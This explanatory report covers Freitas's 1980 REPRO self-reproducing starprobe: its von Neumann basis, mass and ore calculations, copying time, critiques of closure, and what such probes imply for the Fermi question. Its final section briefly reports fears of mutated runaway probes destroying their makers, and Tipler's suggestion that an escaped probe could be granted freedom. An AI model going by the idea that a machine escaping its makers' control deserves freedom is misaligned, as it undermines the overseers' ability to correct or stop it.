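# Freitas's REPRO: a 1980 design for a self-reproducing interstellar probe

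## What Freitas proposed and what he started from

REPRO is a design for an uncrewed starship that would travel to another star, build a copy of itself from material it found there, and launch the copy towards a different star. Many writers call such a craft a von Neumann probe, and arguments about how quickly a civilization could spread through the galaxy often assume one. In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, Freitas (1980) estimated the probe's mass, the material it would have to mine and the time it would need to reproduce. He calculated that it would launch its first copy about a thousand years after arriving.

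In the paper, Robert Freitas thanks Ronald Bracewell, a Stanford radio scientist who had himself proposed sending probes to the stars, for the scepticism that prompted him to write it. Freitas combined the theory of self-copying machines, which was by then thirty years old, with a starship design that the British Interplanetary Society had just finished.

### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

In lectures in 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Living things reproduce without getting simpler, but experience with machine tools suggested that a machine could not. A tool needs both a full description of the object it makes and the means to carry out that description, so it should be more complicated than the object. Von Neumann's answer, published posthumously in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*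 (1966), was to divide the work among units that cannot reproduce on their own.

The constructor, A, takes a coded description of any machine X and assembles X from loose parts, using up the description as it goes. The copier, B, duplicates descriptions. The control unit, C, runs them in order: B copies the description, A builds X from one copy, and C then ties a remaining copy to X and cuts the pair loose. Write φ(X) for the description of X, and let X be the whole apparatus, A + B + C. Then

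(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces another (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

In von Neumann's account, the parent gives away its last description and cannot reproduce again. His editor points out that with one extra copy of the description, parent and offspring are equally able to reproduce.

The scheme works because the machine uses the description in two ways, first as a string to copy without interpreting it and then as instructions to follow. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call this double use the key to avoiding the paradox of self-reference, because the description never has to contain a description of itself. Von Neumann also showed that if any further machine D is added to the description, the offspring will include D as well, which for an interstellar probe would be the ship.

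Von Neumann proved a result about logic. His constructor floats among an unlimited supply of finished parts, and he set fuel and energy aside for later. He admitted that by starting from ready-made parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. He worked out a second version in detail, on a grid of square cells that each switch among 29 states, but died in 1957 before completing it. Taylor and Dorin (2020) recount in *From Idea to Reality* that nobody ran even a simplified form of it on a computer until the 1990s, and add that the basic design cannot maintain itself against damage.

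Freitas answered the objection about ready-made parts by pointing out that humans also need an environment that supplies air, water and food to reproduce, without this counting against them. But he conceded that a starprobe will find no ready-made parts at its destination. It has to make them from rock and gas, and it must carry far more information than any replicating machine built up to then. Most of his paper deals with how to make the parts, the half of the problem that von Neumann left out.

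### Messenger probes, and who first thought of copying them

The reason for sending probes came from Bracewell's *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities* (1960). Astronomers were then preparing to listen for radio signals from the nearest suitable stars. Bracewell thought the nearest advanced civilization was more likely to be at least 100 light years away, with about a thousand equally promising stars within that distance. Its members would be unlikely to run a thousand powerful transmitters for many years on the chance that somebody was listening. They might instead send a modest probe to each star and park it in the star's habitable zone.

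There the probe would draw power from the star and listen for radio signals. When it picked one up, it would send the signal back, and people on the planet would hear an echo delayed by seconds or minutes. If they repeated the echo, that would confirm contact, and the probe would begin its message. Bracewell suggested that the message might open with a television picture of a constellation.

The probes in this scheme do not copy themselves, so the senders must build and launch every one, and searching a thousand stars takes a thousand probes. A self-reproducing probe would spare the senders most of that expense because it would build each new craft from material in the target systems.

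Freitas and Merkle trace that idea in the scientific literature to 1974, when Michael Arbib, a computer scientist and neuroscientist, imagined a machine that "carries out its own synthesis starting from the interstellar gas". Each machine would reproduce every time it travelled a fixed distance, so that the sphere of machines kept a constant density as it expanded from the home planet. Arbib also asked what would happen if the machines began to mutate. Nigel Calder wrote about self-copying probes in *Spaceships of the Mind* (1978), as did Chris Boyce in *Extraterrestrial Encounter* (1979). Also in 1979, the physicist Paul Davies suggested machine-organisms that would grow from seeds on a suitable planet and sprout a radio antenna to report home. Freitas and Merkle describe these last three accounts as informal speculation. In 1980 Freitas credited only Calder and Boyce; he acknowledged Arbib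 later.

Arbib may not have been the first to propose a self-reproducing spacecraft. Taylor and Dorin, in *More Recent Developments*, say the scientist J. D. Bernal proposed one forty-five years before Arbib. But Bernal had in mind living environments that would repair and reproduce themselves rather than an uncrewed probe. Replicating machines in space had also appeared in science fiction by 1950.

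Freitas and Merkle object to the name "von Neumann probe", partly because they found no evidence that von Neumann ever discussed self-replicating machines in connection with interstellar travel. They also object that "von Neumann machine" already means an ordinary computer, which keeps its program in memory and works through it step by step. They suggest "Arbib machines" as an alternative before settling on "self-replicating probes". The older name is still in use, partly because the physicist Frank Tipler used it in 1980 when arguing that extraterrestrial civilizations do not exist.

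### Sizing the ship

Freitas based the vehicle on Daedalus, which a British Interplanetary Society team led by Alan Bond designed between 1973 and 1978. Daedalus was a two-stage rocket driven by 250 small fusion explosions a second in pellets of deuterium and helium-3. It would reach about 12% of the speed of light and pass Barnard's Star, 5.9 light years away, after about fifty years, with no way to slow down. Because helium-3 is scarce on Earth, the team planned to extract it from Jupiter's atmosphere with factories hung from balloons.

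The designers also planned for decades of flight without a crew. The ship would carry two five-tonne repair robots, called wardens, to mend failed components and return them to service. According to Centauri Dreams' *Autonomy and the Interstellar Probe* (2013), the ship would have needed up to 739 tonnes of spare parts if it relied on replacement, but only about 20 tonnes with repair.

Freitas began sizing REPRO with its payload. He increased the Daedalus payload bay from 507 tonnes to 1,000. The largest new item was SEED, a 443-tonne package of machines that would land on a moon and start the copying. He also increased the allowance for wardens from 45 tonnes to 225 and cut the small exploratory craft from 245 tonnes to 100.

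Doubling the payload roughly doubles the size of the rocket needed, which gives a "double Daedalus" with a fully fueled mass of 1.07×10^8 kg (107,000 tonnes). That would be the whole ship on a flyby mission, but REPRO has to stop, and slowing down from 12% of light speed takes as large a rocket as reaching that speed. Freitas therefore assigned the entire double Daedalus to braking.

The double Daedalus must still get up to speed with its fuel unburned, so it becomes the payload of another rocket, which Freitas called the 0th Stage. Daedalus weighed about a hundred times as much at launch as its payload. Freitas applied the same ratio to the double Daedalus's mass of 1.07×10^8 kg, which gave a launch mass of 1.07×10^10 kg, or 10.7 million tonnes. Because the two ratios multiply, each kilogram that comes to rest at the target requires about ten tonnes at launch.

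| | Daedalus | REPRO |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | 507 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |
| Fuel | about 50,000 tonnes | 10.1 million tonnes |
| Everything except fuel | about 4,400 tonnes | 560,000 tonnes |
| Total at launch | 54,500 tonnes | 10.7 million tonnes |
| At the target star | flies past | stops |

The fuel, 1.01×10^10 kg of helium-3 and deuterium, makes up about 95% of the ship's mass. The copying machinery must make the remaining 5.60×10^8 kg from rock, so Freitas needed a list of parts.

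No one had designed a fusion stage of that size, so he scaled its parts by formula. If a component weighs C1 in the first stage of the double Daedalus and C2 in the second, its mass in the new stage is

C0 = 8.86 × (C1/C2) × (C1 + C2).

Most Daedalus components weigh somewhat less per tonne of fuel in the large first stage than in the small second one. In his formula, Freitas assumed that this trend continues in a stage with a hundred times as much fuel as both together. The engine's reaction chamber, for example, weighs 437 tonnes in the first stage and 44 in the second, and the formula gives 42,200 tonnes for the new stage. Freitas checked the reaction chamber and the fuel tanks with their refrigeration against the engineering limits assumed for Daedalus and found substantial agreement, but he did not analyse the other components.

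The design specifies no material for 308,000 tonnes, about 55% of the ship's mass without fuel. Of this, 275,000 tonnes is a single entry for uncommitted mass in the new stage's propellant system. The totals can therefore serve as estimates of scale, but the method is not precise enough to justify three-digit figures.

The second use of the hundred-to-one ratio is also weak, because Daedalus needed two stages to reach 12% of light speed at that ratio, and the 0th Stage is only one. The rocket equation gives a stage's gain in speed as its exhaust speed times the natural logarithm of its full mass divided by its burnt-out mass. With REPRO's masses that quotient is about 16, and with the exhaust speed of Daedalus's first stage, 10,600 km per second, the ship reaches a little under 10% of light speed. Freitas could have reached 12% with a lighter structure or by splitting the stage in two. At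 the lower speed, the flight to Barnard's Star would take somewhat over sixty years instead of about fifty, which hardly matters beside a thousand years of copying.

REPRO's mass without fuel is 560,000 tonnes, more than five times the "dry mass" of 107,000 tons that Freitas and Merkle give in their 2004 book. Their figure is the mass of the double Daedalus with full tanks, and about 100,000 tonnes of it is fuel. The book then adds some ten million tons of fuel. Calculations of the mining or manufacturing effort that use the book's dry mass will start from too low a figure.

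### The flight to Barnard's Star

In Freitas's plan, the launching civilization assembles and fuels REPRO in orbit around Jupiter, close to the helium-3. The 0th Stage burns for 4 years and brings the ship to 12% of light speed. The ship then coasts for 43 years. Near the target it drops the empty stage, turns to face backwards, and fires its two remaining stages one after the other. After 4 years of braking it is moving at less than 10 km per second, slow enough to travel between planets.

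The probe uses the last of its fuel to enter orbit around a gas giant's small moon, ideally one about 100 km across. The giant's atmosphere holds the fuel for the next ship, and the moon supplies the other materials. SEED goes down to the surface and spends 500 years growing into FACTORY, an industrial complex that needs another 500 years to build one new REPRO. Meanwhile, the probe can explore the system with orbiters, balloons and landers, and might eventually send out Bracewell-type messengers.

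The plan needs a gas giant as a source of fuel. Freitas expected most single stars to have at least one, based on a 1970 computer simulation of planet formation. He thought large comets were another plausible source, but judged that too little was known about their size and composition.

### What Freitas claimed for the design

Freitas presented REPRO as "a simple demonstration that such a thing is plausible" and said it was not a set of blueprints. He said its ultimate feasibility was unknown because no one had studied so large a ship in detail. But he argued that no one who accepts Daedalus can seriously question REPRO's basic plausibility, because a fleet of about 200 Daedalus vehicles could place 1,000 tonnes in orbit at Barnard's Star.

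That argument covers only the transport, and only for readers who already trust the Daedalus engine. For the copying machinery, Freitas assumed space and manufacturing technology about ten times better than that of 1980, and in several places he simply improved an existing industrial figure by a factor of ten.

Freitas estimated that REPRO would cost roughly $10^14, compared with $10^12 for Daedalus. At those prices, REPRO pays off only if it and its descendants report from at least a hundred times as many planetary systems as Daedalus would.

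Most people read Freitas's paper in a free web version, which carries a notice that it derives from an earlier draft and may differ substantially from the printed article. The British Interplanetary Society sells the published text, and exact figures from the web version are worth checking against it.

Freitas left nanotechnology out of the design, as he and Merkle later noted, but he did consider a much smaller probe. An unmodified Daedalus could use 200 tonnes of its payload for a small fusion rocket, fired backwards as the ship passed the star. By the hundred-to-one rule, this would bring 2,000 kg to rest in the target system, and the ship would need no 0th Stage. But SEED would have to shrink from 443 tonnes to two. If its ore-processing plant still needed 124 separate refineries, each could weigh no more than 3.2 kg. Freitas did not rule this out but considered it far beyond the technology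 he was assuming, and he kept the ten-million-tonne ship.

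## How long the probe takes to copy itself

Freitas gave SEED 500 years to grow into FACTORY and FACTORY another 500 to build the next ship. To find out whether machines of reasonable size could meet that schedule, he worked backwards from the finished ship. He listed the elements in it, calculated how much rock would yield them, and sized the machines needed to dig, refine and shape that rock in the time allowed.

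### What the ship is made of

Freitas kept the materials that the Daedalus designers had specified and estimated the rest from US consumption. He averaged consumption over 1972–76, broke the total down by element, and left out goods with no use on a starship, such as sand, carbon black for tyres and silver for coins. The resulting mixture is 73% iron, and he assumed that SEED's machinery would have the same composition. For the unspecified parts of the ship itself, he kept the full consumption figure only for elements used mostly in aerospace, electronics and optics, and cut the others to a thousandth, which gave a mixture that is 84% aluminium.

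The inventory covers 84 elements, by Freitas and Merkle's count. It ranges from 363,000 tonnes of aluminium to about 16 milligrams of radium, and includes 63,900 tonnes of molybdenum and 5,890 tonnes of iron. American consumption is a crude guide to what a starship needs, but it hardly affects the copying time, because that depends mainly on molybdenum, and about 98% of the molybdenum is in parts whose materials the Daedalus team had specified.

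### From rock to refineries

Freitas assumed that the moon has the average composition of asteroids, as estimated from meteorites: about three-quarters silicate, a fifth nickel-iron, and the rest iron sulphide. The ore flow is the mass of this rock that FACTORY must process each second. For each element, it equals the mass needed, divided by the element's share of the rock and by the number of seconds in 500 years. Molybdenum makes up 1.6 parts per million of the rock, so

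6.39×10^7 kg ÷ (1.6×10^-6 × 1.57×10^10 s) = 2,540 kg/s.

The ship contains nearly six times as much aluminium, but 2.1 kg/s is enough because aluminium makes up 1.1% of the rock. Freitas added up the flows for all the elements and got 3,860 kg/s, including 662 kg/s for beryllium and 189 kg/s for rhodium. Over 500 years, FACTORY would process 60 billion tonnes of rock from a ring-shaped pit 20 metres deep and at least 20 km in radius.

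Adding the flows assumes that each element comes from separate rock. If the refineries could extract everything from the same rock, the 2,540 kg/s needed for molybdenum would also supply all the other elements, and the total would fall by a third.

To convert the flow into a mass of machinery, Freitas used a published design for a plant that extracts aluminium from lunar soil. The plant weighs 4,750 tonnes and processes 31 kg of soil per second, or 6.53×10^-6 kg per second for each kilogram of plant. He assumed that future technology would improve this tenfold. The refineries in FACTORY then weigh

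3,860 ÷ (6.53×10^-5) = 5.91×10^7 kg,

or 59,100 tonnes, equivalent to about 124 refineries of 475 tonnes each.

Freitas explicitly assumed the tenfold gain. He also assumed, less visibly, that the aluminium plant is typical. That plant was designed for soil containing 5.6% aluminium, and he assumed that recovering a metal present at 1.6 parts per million takes no more equipment per kilogram of rock than recovering aluminium does. Two-thirds of the refineries' mass depends on this assumption, which probably favours the design.

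Freitas looked for ways to reduce the ore flow. FACTORY could make molybdenum and eight other elements by bombarding more common ones with neutrons from a fusion reactor, which would cut the flow to 1,110 kg/s. But the power supply would weigh nearly seven times as much as FACTORY, so he rejected the idea. He thought it more promising to redesign the ship around elements abundant on the moon, which might cut the mass or the copying time by a factor of ten or more.

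### The other machines

Freitas sized most of the other machines in a similar way, by dividing the required flow by the output of a comparable machine.

| Machines | Task | In SEED (tonnes) | In FACTORY (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refineries | extract elements from rock | 111 | 59,100 |
| Aerostats | collect fuel from the gas giant's atmosphere | 54 | 101,000 |
| Tankers | carry fuel to the moon | 0 | 71,600 |
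| Wardens | maintain and repair | 0 | 39,100 |
| Computers and memory | control; store the design | 64 | 7,610 |
| Miners | find and dig rock | 5 | 2,570 |
| Fabricators and assemblers | make parts and join them | 165 | 54 |
| All other types | hauling, storage, alloys, inspection, power | 10 | 2,330 |
| Uncommitted | | 34 | 63,000 |
| Total | | 443 | 346,000 |

The web version of the paper prints the mass of FACTORY's computers as 7.61×10^7 kg. The correct figure is 7.61×10^6 kg, which agrees with both the column total and the computers' power consumption of 761 kW at 0.1 watts per kilogram.

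Half of FACTORY's mass is aerostats and tankers, which are used only to supply fuel. The aerostats are the balloon-borne factories of the Daedalus plan, and about 21 must be working at any time to collect enough helium-3. Freitas expected each to last only 19 years, so FACTORY has to build 560 of them.

In SEED, the difficulty is making chips. Freitas estimated that each kilogram of chip-making machinery produces a billionth of a kilogram of chips per second. At that rate, SEED would need 709 tonnes of fabricators to make FACTORY's computers on time, well over SEED's entire mass. He proposed having half of the machines spend the first 267 years making additional general-purpose machines, all of which would then switch to making electronics. This reduces the fabricators and assemblers to 165 tonnes, still more than a third of SEED's mass. The plan works only if a machine that shapes girders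 can be rebuilt into one that makes chips.

### Growth, and where the 500 years come from

Because SEED makes more of its own machinery, it grows exponentially. Its mass after a time t is

M(t) = M_s · exp(Xt),

where M_s is the 443 tonnes that land and X is the mass of new machinery that each kilogram of existing machinery makes per year. After 500 years, Xt is 6.66. SEED has then multiplied 781 times and weighs 346,000 tonnes.

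To find X, Freitas asked how fast a fully grown SEED could produce more of itself if it did not switch to building a ship. A kilogram of ship takes about 110 tonnes of rock, and a kilogram of SEED's machinery only 27. The same refineries can therefore turn out 4.1 times as much machinery as ship. Write T for the length of each phase and M_f for FACTORY's mass. A FACTORY that can build a ship of 5.60×10^8 kg in time T must satisfy

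XT = 4.1 × 5.60×10^8 ÷ M_f, and M_f = 4.43×10^5 × exp(XT).

These two equations give XT = 6.66 and M_f = 3.46×10^8 kg for any value of T, because T appears only in the product XT. Freitas assumed the value of 500 years rather than deriving it. A value of 100 years would have given the same FACTORY and the same 781-fold growth, but with X five times as high.

The mass of SEED's machines limits how short T can be. Halving T would double the ore flow and the mass of the refineries. At 500 years, the machines make up all but 7.7% of SEED's 443 tonnes. If their masses rise in inverse proportion to T, they reach 443 tonnes at about 460 years. Given Freitas's estimates of what each machine can do, 500 years is therefore close to the shortest T possible for a SEED of this mass.

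Those estimates matter most for refining. Without the tenfold gain, the refineries in SEED would weigh 1,110 tonnes, two and a half times the planned weight of SEED as a whole. The power estimate matters much less, because even if the fusion plants delivered only a tenth of the 10,000 watts per kilogram that Freitas assumed, FACTORY's power supply would weigh only about 5,000 tonnes.

If SEED skipped the growth phase and started building the ship at once, it would take 781 times as long as FACTORY, or 390,000 years. If it grew for 1,000 years instead of 500, it would weigh 270 million tonnes and could launch three probes every two years. At the same growth rate and with no improvement in the machines, about 640 years of growth followed by 75 of building would produce the first copy sooner than Freitas's equal split, with a generation time of roughly 720 years.

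The doubling time during growth is ln 2 ÷ X, or 52 years. Freitas and Merkle give 53.7 years, which follows from rounding the growth rate to 1.3% and compounding it once a year.

### The stored description

SEED also carries a description of everything it has to build, as von Neumann's scheme requires. Freitas estimated its length using 10,000 bits per kilogram, a typical figure for manufactured machines. For FACTORY and the ship together, this comes to 9×10^12 bits, a little over a terabyte. SEED carries six copies, which weigh 54 tonnes on the magnetic disks and tapes of 1980. A pocket-sized drive now holds as much, so this part of the design has become far easier.

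Three of the six copies of the probe's data stay near FACTORY, whose computers read two in parallel and check the third if they disagree. Vehicles bury the other three on the far side of the moon in case of a catastrophe at the site. Before the new ship leaves, the computers compare at least three of the old copies and write the result to six blank stores, which helps keep errors from building up over generations. As in von Neumann's scheme, no store has to contain a description of itself.

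### Can the machines make all their own parts?

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study on a self-copying lunar factory, defines closure as a system's ability to supply itself with every material, part and assembly technique it uses. Freitas showed that the moon and the gas giant contain the elements REPRO needs, in amounts that his machines could extract if they performed as he assumed. For parts and techniques, he assumed full closure.

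The metallurgist Peter Marinko challenges that assumption in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026). He accepts that physics permits such probes but argues that the phrase "mines local material and builds a copy" conceals the hardest part. He takes his figures from the NASA study, which starts from a 100-ton seed. Marinko puts the closure it assumed at 90–96%, with "vitamins" from home making up the rest. He objects that the missing few per cent are the hardest items to make, such as chips, precision bearings and sensors.

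A lunar factory can receive those items from Earth, but REPRO would have to carry them, and its payload is far too small. FACTORY and the new ship without fuel together weigh 906,000 tonnes. At 96% closure by mass, the missing 4% would come to 36,000 tonnes, while the payload is only 1,000 tonnes. The next generation would then need another 36,000 tonnes. REPRO therefore needs closure above 99.9%, so Marinko's point is a stronger objection to REPRO than to the factory he took his figures from.

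**Ore concentration.** Plants on Earth use gravity, water and air to separate useful minerals from waste rock. For the lunar factory, which would have a sixth of Earth's gravity, Freitas and Zachary (1981) propose sorting the minerals with electric fields. REPRO's moon has less than 1% of Earth's gravity. Readers who replied to Marinko suggested spinning the equipment and pulling out metallic iron and nickel with magnets. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, describes separating and purifying iron, nickel and cobalt by reacting them with carbon monoxide at different temperatures and pressures. These methods answer the objection well for the common metals, but not for molybdenum, beryllium and the other trace elements, which are the reason REPRO processes nearly all of its rock.

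**Furnace linings.** A furnace needs a heat-resistant lining, which must itself be made in a furnace. Marinko calls this a chicken-and-egg problem that no study he knows of has worked through in detail. The problem is less serious than he suggests, because SEED lands with working refineries and only needs to make new linings before the old ones fail. Freitas and Zachary have the lunar factory's chemical plant make the linings, but Freitas does not discuss the task for REPRO. Ellery proposes using alumina for parts that must withstand great heat and extracting metals at 900–1,000 °C without melting them.

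**Insulation.** Almost all electrical insulation on Earth is plastic made from oil, but there are strong replies to this objection. Several readers pointed out that carbon is plentiful in some asteroids and that ordinary chemistry can turn it into plastics. REPRO's aerostats already collect carbon along with the fuel. Ellery's list of materials replaces all oil-based plastics with glass, ceramics and silicones.

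The difficulty of making chips is an objection to both designs, and nobody has answered it fully. Freitas based his figure for chip-making on 1970s factories, with a one-tonne robot replacing each worker, and left out the many suppliers a chip plant depends on. Ellery told Space.com, in *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, that making solid-state electronics would be "virtually impossible on the moon". He proposes vacuum tubes, which need little more than tungsten, nickel, an iron-nickel-cobalt alloy and glass. Because tubes are bulky, he would wire them as analogue neural networks rather than as conventional processors. By 2022 his group had not yet printed the tubes. Carrying finished chips is easier now than in 1980, since modern computers would weigh far less than FACTORY's 7,610 tonnes, but the supply would have to last for every later generation.

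**Ageing.** Marinko is thinking of voyages lasting tens of thousands of years, but REPRO's flight to Barnard's Star takes 51 years, about as long as the Voyager spacecraft have kept working. The machines face a harder test after landing, because they must run for a thousand years. Freitas took his allowance for spare parts from Daedalus, at 0.09% of a machine's mass per year. At that rate, replacing the whole machine takes about 1,100 years. But he also wrote that industrial plants generally have a working life of 30 years at most, and he used that figure in setting the aerostats' 19 years.

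At Freitas's growth rate, SEED needs about 75 years to make its own mass in new machinery. If its parts last less than that on average, it shrinks. Marinko makes the same general point when he writes that "replication must outrun degradation". Repairing worn parts instead of replacing whole machines would help, but SEED's machinery would still have to last much longer than that of the factories from which the design takes its other figures. In *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2025), Ellery likewise measures closure by the ratio of a machine's physical output to its input.

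### Smaller seeds and shorter times

Later designers have mostly tried to shrink the seed. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) asked how much of itself a small probe could copy with existing or near-term technology. Their probe weighs under 100 kg, not counting the parts it stores for its offspring. It scoops up asteroid material, mixes metal powder with a binder, and prints structural parts with a 5-kg printer. It can reproduce about 70% of itself. The rest, including chips, sensors, solar cells, lenses and wiring, comes from Earth, because the machines that print electronics weigh more than 100 kg and would be hard to copy.

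The probe depends on sunlight, so it cannot leave the solar system, and it stops reproducing when the stored parts in the original cargo run out. Borgue and Hein still expect it to save on launch costs compared with ordinary probes, after 7 copies at 75% closure or 4 at 90%. They do not give a copying time.

Ellery aims for full closure with a seed much smaller than SEED. In *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024), he proposes landing 10 tonnes on the Moon and letting the machinery grow to 100 tonnes before it copies itself. His group has extracted silica and alumina, the raw material for aluminium, from simulated lunar rock and has 3D-printed electric motors. The prototype motor he described in 2022 still had wound coils and needed some hand assembly. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), he adds that lunar materials would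 suffice for a Magnox nuclear reactor, an early British design. These results support individual steps, but no one has yet combined them in a machine that can copy itself.

Ellery suggests a copying time of "only a few years at most" for an interstellar probe. This is shorter than Freitas's estimate partly because the ship is different. Ellery favours propulsion without onboard propellant, such as sails pushed by light, so the probe needs neither the aerostats nor the tankers that make up half of FACTORY. It would also need much faster machinery. At SEED's growth rate, growing from 10 to 100 tonnes would alone take about 170 years, so copying the probe in a few years requires machinery that reproduces its own mass dozens of times faster than Freitas assumed.

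## How fast such probes could fill the galaxy, and what that says about the Fermi question

Whether a thousand years per copy is slow depends on how many stars the senders want to reach. In *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, Valdes and Freitas (1980) calculated how many reports a civilization would receive over time from ordinary probes and from self-reproducing ones. They assumed that one star in ten is habitable, which put the target stars about 13 light-years apart, and that every probe cruises at a tenth of the speed of light.

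In the ordinary programme, the home civilization builds a new probe every 10 years. In the self-reproducing programme, it spends 100 years building one probe and then stops. That probe and its descendants each explore one star and copy themselves on REPRO's schedule, except that each factory goes on to launch another copy every 500 years.

With a launch every ten years, the ordinary programme covers about 1,000 stars in 10,000 years, out to roughly 100 light-years. Up to that point, ordinary probes that each visit one star send home more information than self-reproducing probes do. But the number of ordinary probes grows only in proportion to time, while self-reproducing probes multiply. Past 1,000 stars, the ordinary programme can match them only if each of its probes visits many stars. Beyond about a million stars and 1,000 light-years, self-reproducing probes send home more information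 even if the ordinary probes never wear out.

Valdes and Freitas found that these thresholds hardly changed when they varied the cruise speed from 1% to 50% of light speed. Cutting the copying time tenfold multiplied the number of stars explored by 10 to 100 but did not change the conclusions. If a self-reproducing probe costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, which is Freitas's figure, it becomes cheaper per star after about 100 stars. If it costs 1,000 times as much, it becomes cheaper after about 1,000.

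A civilization that wants to survey its neighbourhood within 10,000 years therefore has little reason to build a REPRO, unless it cares more about cost than speed. Self-reproducing probes suit civilizations with much longer plans. Valdes and Freitas would expect an ordinary alien probe found in the solar system to have come from within about 1,000 light-years, and a self-reproducing one from much farther away.

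### How fast the front moves

Suppose that probes travel a distance d between stars at an average speed v, and that each launches its first offspring a time T after arriving. The edge of the region they have reached then advances at

u = d ÷ (d/v + T).

The table applies this formula to a galaxy 100,000 light-years across. Each short hop matches REPRO's flight to Barnard's Star, 5.9 light-years in 51 years, and each long hop takes about 835 years at the same cruising speed. The crossing times were calculated for this report from Freitas's figures, and he did not publish them himself.

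| Time from arrival to first copy | Crossing time, 5.9-light-year hops | Crossing time, 100-light-year hops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.9 million years | 0.8 million years |
| 1,000 years (REPRO) | 18 million years | 1.8 million years |
| 390,000 years (no growth phase) | 6.6 billion years | 390 million years |

The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so whether probes take one million or 18 million years to cross it matters little to the Fermi question. But without the growth phase, probes moving from star to neighbouring star would need 6.6 billion years, longer than the Earth has existed. An argument that such probes should have arrived by now therefore depends on the growth phase, though not on its exact length.

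Longer hops reduce the total time spent at stops because the probes make fewer of them. REPRO coasts for most of its flight, so it could go 100 light-years on the same fuel if its parts lasted, and later copies could visit the stars it had skipped. With hops that long, even probes without a growth phase would cross the galaxy in 390 million years. However, their machines would have to keep working for 390,000 years at each stop, and Freitas gave industrial plants a working life of 30 years at most.

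*Where Are They?* (2008), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives a shorter crossing time than REPRO's short hops allow. He estimates that probes could colonize the galaxy in "a couple of million years" at a tenth of light speed, or in twenty million at a hundredth. Both figures are about twice the travel time alone. At a tenth of light speed, the first figure allows thousand-year stops only if the hops are about 100 light-years long. With hops of 5.9 light-years, each stop could last only 59 years. Bostrom adds that the exact numbers matter little, because intelligent life takes billions of years to evolve.

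The formula also assumes that at least one copy is always heading straight outwards. Drake (1985) describes an alternative from William Newman and Carl Sagan, in which colonization spreads through a galaxy like a diffusing gas. Travellers who choose their directions at random often turn back into explored space, which slows the front. This is a reasonable model of settlers who move on when a planet fills up, but it fits probes less well because their designers can give each one an outward target.

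### Tipler's argument

The Fermi question asks why we see no sign of extraterrestrial civilizations if some had time to spread. In 1975 Michael Hart answered that there are none in our galaxy, because otherwise they would be here. According to Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II*, Hart calculated that ships travelling at a tenth of light speed would cross the galaxy in 650,000 years without stopping, or in two million years with short stops.

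Frank Tipler replaced Hart's settlers with self-reproducing machines. Tipler (1981), in *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan translation of his 1980 paper, uses the same formula for the front. He calculates that probes making 5-light-year hops at a twentieth of light speed, and taking 100 years to build a copy, would cross the galaxy in 4 million years. With chemical rockets, the crossing would take 300 million years. Each hop would then take about 17,000 years, so REPRO's thousand-year stop would lengthen the crossing by only 6%.

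Tipler's argument has four premises:

- Self-reproducing probes are possible.
- If other civilizations had existed, at least one would have launched such probes.
- The probes would have had time to reach us.
- We would have noticed them.

Since we have noticed none, Tipler concludes that we are the only civilization in the galaxy able to communicate between the stars.

REPRO is evidence that such probes are possible and of how long they would need to fill the galaxy, but not of whether anyone would launch them or whether we would notice them. The argument about time is strong even if Freitas was far too optimistic. If each copy took 100,000 years instead of 1,000, probes making short hops would still cross the galaxy in 1.7 billion years. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) reports a similar figure from the astronomer Jason Wright, who calculates that probes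 no faster than Voyager could reach every star within 2 billion years.

It is less certain that such probes are possible. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of letters in the March 1982 Physics Today, the astrophysicist Jonathan Katz objected that nobody had any idea how to build a machine that turns "rocks into rockets". Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, answers that life already copies itself, so matter can clearly do it. Katz had accepted this, but he doubted that anything much simpler or smaller than life could do it, or that it could survive the journey and multiply in a hostile environment. Freitas did not settle the question, because he assumed full closure.

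### Would anyone launch one?

Frank Drake, a radio astronomer who had long searched for alien signals, objected to the amount of energy required. In his letter to Physics Today, he estimated that launching such a probe at a tenth of light speed would take as much energy as the United States produces in a hundred years. He thought a civilization would rather use that energy to improve its own planetary system.

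Tipler replied that the energy would come from fusion fuel carried by the ship, not from power stations on the ground. He put the cost at about $10^14, the same as Freitas's estimate for REPRO, and expected it to fall a thousandfold over 400 years as raw materials became cheaper relative to wages. He also proposed a cheaper plan to send the first probe to a nearby star by chemical rocket, for $3–30 billion, and have it build fast ships there. Under that plan, the senders would wait at least 10,000 years for any results.

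Michael Gerver, a physicist at MIT, wrote that the chance of any species paying for such a project might be less than one in ten billion. In that case, every habitable planet in the galaxy could have produced intelligent life without any species launching a probe. Bostrom answers that reluctance explains the silence only if it is universal and permanent. A civilization that stays at home might change its mind after fifty thousand years, and a single one that expands is enough to fill the galaxy. This is a good reply if there have been many civilizations with different aims, but if there have been only a handful, all of them may have preferred to spend the money on something else.

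Sagan and Newman gave a different reason for restraint in 1983. As Wiley reports their argument, a prudent civilization would never build self-reproducing probes, because a mutated line might destroy its makers or convert all the matter in the galaxy into copies of itself. Tipler had already suggested three precautions or consolations:

- The makers could weave the controls so deeply into the program that a copy without them would not work.
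- They could have the probes establish colonies of their own species, which would destroy any strays.
- They could accept an escaped probe as an intelligent being with a right to its freedom.

Wiley compares the risk of runaway probes with the risk of cancer. Probes would have to copy themselves about 100 billion times to fill the galaxy, while the cells of a human body divide about 10,000 trillion times in a lifetime, and many people never develop a malignant tumour. He infers that the risk of a runaway line somewhere in the galaxy is about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer, before counting any benefit from deliberate engineering. The calculation assumes that a probe is no more likely to go wrong in copying than a cell is in dividing, and there are no data on that. A runaway probe could also do far more harm than a tumour, since it might threaten every inhabited planet rather than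 one person.

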